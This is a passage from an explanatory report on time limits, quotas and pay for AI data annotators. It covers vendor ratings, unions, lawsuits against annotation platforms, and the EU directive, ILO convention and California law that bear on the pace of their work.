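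| ILO Convention No. 193 | No article | Disclosure and data safeguards | Review of automated refusals to pay | Platforms in countries that ratify it |
| California's AB 701 | Written quotas that leave time for breaks | Workers can see their own speed data | Not covered | Large warehouses |

### Guidelines for developers and ratings of vendors

In its guidelines for the developers who set budgets and deadlines, Partnership on AI recommends timing tasks in pilots, basing piece rates on the local living wage, and paying for all completed work except in cases of obvious abuse or fraud. An annotator who takes nine minutes over a five-minute task would still earn the full rate. But if the software withdraws the task after five minutes, the annotator hasn't completed it, and it is unclear whether the guidelines cover the lost time. The guidelines also don't require developers to publish how much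 time they allow for each task, so outsiders cannot easily tell who follows them.

Fairwork investigates companies' practices and awards up to ten points after interviewing managers, checking documents and hearing from workers. A company must address high job strain, allow an hour of breaks in every eight hours of work, and let workers appeal decisions made by AI systems. It could lose points if a very short time allowance caused strain or pushed pay below the minimum wage, but Fairwork does not score the allowance itself.

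*Fairwork AI Ratings 2024/5* (Alyanak, Brittain and colleagues, 2025) evaluated Humans in the Loop, a Bulgarian company that provides annotation work to refugees and people in conflict zones. The company made 14 changes during the evaluation and scored 6 out of 10. It raised its minimum pay from €4 to €5 an hour and began asking at least 10% of its workers each quarter how much money had reached them. The first survey found that fees and other deductions could take up to 40% of expected earnings in some places. The company then told its partner organisations to deduct no more than 10% for bank and conversion fees.

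Humans in the Loop also softened its penalty for workers who withdrew after saying they were available. They used to receive a strike, and three strikes meant six months without offers of work. Workers no longer receive strikes for missed or late tasks if they can document a reason such as illness or caring for a relative, but the listed reasons do not include a task being harder than expected.

Humans in the Loop sets its piece rates by timing workers in short trials. If the average is three minutes per item, a rate of €5 an hour becomes 25 cents per item, and someone who needs four minutes earns €3.75 an hour. The company has agreed to survey workers about their actual hourly pay and the time they spend redoing rejected work, which could expose such shortfalls.

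This is good evidence that an outside rating can change the policies of a willing company, although Humans in the Loop had already intended to raise pay. The company is small, with about 125 active workers per quarter, and Alyanak and colleagues received only 19 survey responses and interviewed six workers. They identified 116 outsourcing companies that do data work, but Fairwork had formally scored only Humans in the Loop and Sama against these principles. The study did not measure whether better conditions made the labels more accurate.

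Fairwork also offers certification to companies that buy data work and want to include its standards in their contracts with vendors. This could reduce time pressure more than rating vendors alone, because the buyer could agree to change its own deadlines.

### Organising and bargaining

Annotators can bargain over time allowances even if no law regulates them. The Alphabet Workers Union organises contractors and vendors' staff as well as Alphabet's own employees. In the union's *New Report Details Exploitative Working Conditions of U.S. Data Workers* (2025), its president, Parul Koul, called on data workers to organise for a real say over their conditions. Complaints in the accompanying survey included short time allowances.

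The raters' best-documented gains are in pay and jobs. Those on Google projects at Appen got a raise, and the six people Appen dismissed in 2023 got their jobs back. Their return did not settle their allegation that Appen had retaliated against them.

A vendor may be unable to give raters more time per task without its client's approval. Google, however, said that its vendors set raters' hours, pay and tasks. As a result, neither company may accept responsibility for a deadline. Contractors on platforms such as Outlier are in an even weaker position, because the American law that protects employees' right to bargain excludes independent contractors.

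In May 2023, more than 150 people in Nairobi who had worked on systems for Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT voted to form a union of content moderators. Kenyan annotators also have the Data Labelers Association. These groups can discuss quotas with employers, but their existence does not show that any employer has relaxed one.

Some companies consult workers without bargaining. Humans in the Loop has an advisory board with a representative from each country where it operates. Such a board can tell managers that a time allowance is too short, but it can't make them negotiate. Fairwork gave the company no points for representation because some subcontracted workers had never heard of the board and the company had not clearly committed to bargaining with an independent union.

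### Lawsuits over unpaid time

Workers have also sued over unpaid time on tasks that overran, mostly claiming that a platform should have treated them as employees. Steve McKinney filed a class action against Scale AI in San Francisco, according to Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025). He alleges that Scale promised $25 to $40 an hour but used algorithms to reduce or refuse payment when projects ran past their time limits.

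Clarkson Law Firm's *scale ai misclassifies workers* describes a class action alleging that Scale required unpaid training and unpaid time learning projects. It also alleges that people who raised concerns were more likely to lose their positions. Clarkson was seeking more clients when it published this account. Scale says it works hard to pay people fairly.

Employees have a right to the minimum wage, but genuine independent contractors do not. In the earlier example of capped pay, an annotator who took nine minutes over each five-minute task earned $10 an hour. California's minimum wage in 2025 was $16.50, so a vendor there would have owed an employee at least $6.50 more per hour.

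Winning employee status could therefore end some unpaid overruns without lengthening the allowance. It could even lead to stricter enforcement, because a vendor that must pay for all nine minutes loses money when an annotator is slow and so has a reason to dismiss that person.

King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*, a post on a law firm's blog, reports a payment over claims that Scale misclassified annotators. The post is weak evidence for the amount, which needs confirmation from court records or a major news outlet. Even a confirmed settlement would not be a finding that Scale broke the law or that its time limits were too short.

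The claim that Surge AI docked pay under near-impossible time limits is also an allegation. The lawsuits filed against Mercor after its data breach concern screenshots and other sensitive data. They might lead vendors to store less information about annotators, but they do not challenge time limits on tasks.

### The EU Platform Work Directive

The Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), comes closer than any other European law to regulating the pace of annotation. It bars platforms from using automated monitoring or decision-making systems in a way that puts "undue pressure" on platform workers, according to EU-OSHA (2024), the EU agency for safety and health at work.

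An activity score that falls while an annotator is reading could break this rule, and so could software that locks annotators' accounts for releasing too many tasks. A quota that a team lead keeps in a spreadsheet probably would not, because no automated system applies the pressure. National authorities and courts will have to decide how much pressure is undue.

The directive uses "platform worker" only for people with an employment relationship, so this rule does not protect genuine freelancers. However, people are legally presumed to be employees if the platform directs and controls their work. A platform can challenge the presumption, but strict timers and activity scores may make it harder to argue that an annotator works independently.

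Platforms must also explain how their automated systems monitor and evaluate people, and consult workers' representatives before introducing or substantially changing these systems, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU: Act Now on Gig Worker Protections* (2026). Platforms may not track people who are off duty. Disclosure alone could reduce rushing, since annotators would no longer have to finish well within an unknown time limit to be safe.

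According to Littler's *EU Platform Work Directive*, the rules cover online work only if the person does it in the EU, wherever the platform has its headquarters. An annotator in Berlin who works for an American platform could therefore have these rights, but Grace, who trained Meta's systems from Nairobi, would not.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so on time, according to 444.hu's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (2026), which cites a count by EUobserver. About ten others had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of the rules. Germany had not published a draft by late November, according to Human Rights Watch.

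Unions also warn that some governments plan to weaken existing labour laws, as Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline*. The European Commission can take governments that miss the deadline to court, which can lead to fines. In 2025, the EU's top court fined Germany €34 million for its delay in implementing a directive on whistleblowers. For now, most annotators in the EU cannot rely on a complete national version of the new rules.

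### The ILO convention

On 12 June 2026, the ILO's annual conference adopted Convention No. 193 by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. Its scope includes data labelling and content moderation on platforms (Human Rights Watch, *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work*, 2026). The convention binds only countries that ratify it and takes effect a year after the second ratification, so it could not apply anywhere before June 2027.

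The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) has no article on quotas, pace or working time. It does require platforms to tell workers about automated systems that monitor or evaluate them. Workers can request a written explanation of significant automated decisions that harm their access to work. They can also ask for a review, "as appropriate", if such a decision leaves them unpaid or suspends their account.

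AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* reports the complaint of an Outlier worker who says they earned $20 to $30, then received a notice that their account was suspended for a policy breach, and that no payment arrived. Outlier replied to AlgorithmWatch but did not answer its specific questions. If an automated system decided on the suspension, a review could uncover a mistake. A review of an expired task is less promising because it might establish only that the annotator took more than five minutes, not whether that limit was reasonable.

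The convention's pay rules have a similar limitation. Countries must ensure that platforms pay the full amount due under laws, collective agreements or contracts. If a freelancer's contract pays for five minutes and the work takes nine, the amount due may still be five minutes' pay. The convention requires a minimum wage only for platform workers in an employment relationship and asks governments to consider one for others, although National Law Review's *ILO Adopts First Global Labor Standard for Platform Work* (2026) describes it as a protection for all platform workers.

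In *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, the labour lawyer Valerio De Stefano (2026) interprets the convention more broadly. He includes work intensification, unpaid waiting and continuous surveillance among the health risks of platform work, and argues that governments should promote collective bargaining over how automated systems affect work intensity. His reading of the articles on health and on the responsible use of automated systems is plausible, but neither mentions intensity or speed. De Stefano assisted the workers' side in the negotiations, and employers are likely to prefer a narrower reading.

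Most of the convention's duties fall on platforms and intermediaries such as subcontractors. The client has few clear obligations, even though its budget and delivery date often determine how much time annotators get. A platform could fully explain its timer and still be unable to give annotators more time without losing money on the contract.

### A quota law for warehouses

California's AB 701, in force since 2022, regulates quotas directly but covers only large warehouses. Employers must give workers a written description of each quota and of what may happen if they miss it. A quota may not prevent workers from taking meal and rest breaks, using the toilet or following safety rules. Workers who believe a quota has prevented any of these can request its description and their own speed data for the previous 90 days.

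De Stefano proposed a similar concept for platforms in *ILO Platform Workers Convention* (De Stefano, 2025), a draft treaty he wrote at the request of the International Trade Union Confederation before the final ILO negotiations. The draft defines a quota as a required or recommended speed, or number of tasks in a set period, that a worker can face consequences for missing. This definition would cover an average estimated time if raters could lose work for exceeding it. The adopted convention does not mention quotas.

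A version of AB 701 for annotators would make time allowances easier to challenge, because workers could compare the written figure with their own records. But it would not guarantee enough time for careful judgement. A vendor could allow every break and still give a rater three minutes for a medicine dose check that takes six. To protect the quality of the data, the law would also have to require a trial showing that annotators can follow the instructions in the time allowed.

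Vendors might also deny having quotas. California fined Amazon $5.9 million in 2024 for failing to give workers at two warehouses written notice of their quotas. Amazon disputed the fine and said it did not have fixed quotas. An annotation vendor that ranks people against their colleagues, or keeps its thresholds secret, could make the same argument.

### Effects on data, costs and jobs

Longer time allowances could make useful data cheaper or more expensive. In the earlier example with random errors, hurried labels cost 42% more than careful ones for the same amount of information if hurrying raises the error rate from 10% to 25%, but 27% less if it raises the rate only to 15%.

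A rule that slowed all annotation equally would save money on some tasks and waste it on others. Legislators can't know the right time for every type of task, but they could require vendors to run trials, disclose how much time they allow, and pay annotators for any extra time they need. These requirements would leave short limits in place where they do no harm.

Clients may not choose careful work even when it can be cheaper overall, because they see the price per label long before any damage to a model. A vendor that allows nine minutes per task may therefore lose the contract to one that promises five. A law that applied to both would remove this disadvantage.

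Such a rule is less effective if clients can move the work to a country without it. Alyanak and colleagues found that 94% of the outsourcing companies whose locations they could identify had at least some of their workers in the Global South, and 80% had all of them there. Rules that apply only in Europe or California would not cover most of these workers. India, where 46% of the companies employed people, abstained on the ILO convention, and the United States voted against it.

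Clients can move work quickly, as Google did when it left Appen a year after workers there got a raise, though it cited efficiency as the reason. Work that needs local knowledge, such as checking answers about American state law or judging tone in Setswana, is harder to move, so rules on its pace are more likely to hold.

Higher costs could also speed up the shift to AI feedback. If a human preference comparison took 80% longer and its price rose from $1.30 to $2.34, an AI comparison would still cost one or two cents. But human comparisons already cost at least 65 times as much, so developers who still buy them presumably want something AI feedback does not provide. The increase would matter most on tasks where human and AI feedback are almost equally useful.

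Some annotators worry that AI will replace them, and 36% of respondents in the union survey believed they were training it to do their own jobs. Their answers don't show how many jobs developers will replace. Keeping time allowances short may not protect those jobs, because an annotator who only has time to ask a chatbot for its verdict adds little to what an AI judge could provide for a fraction of the price.
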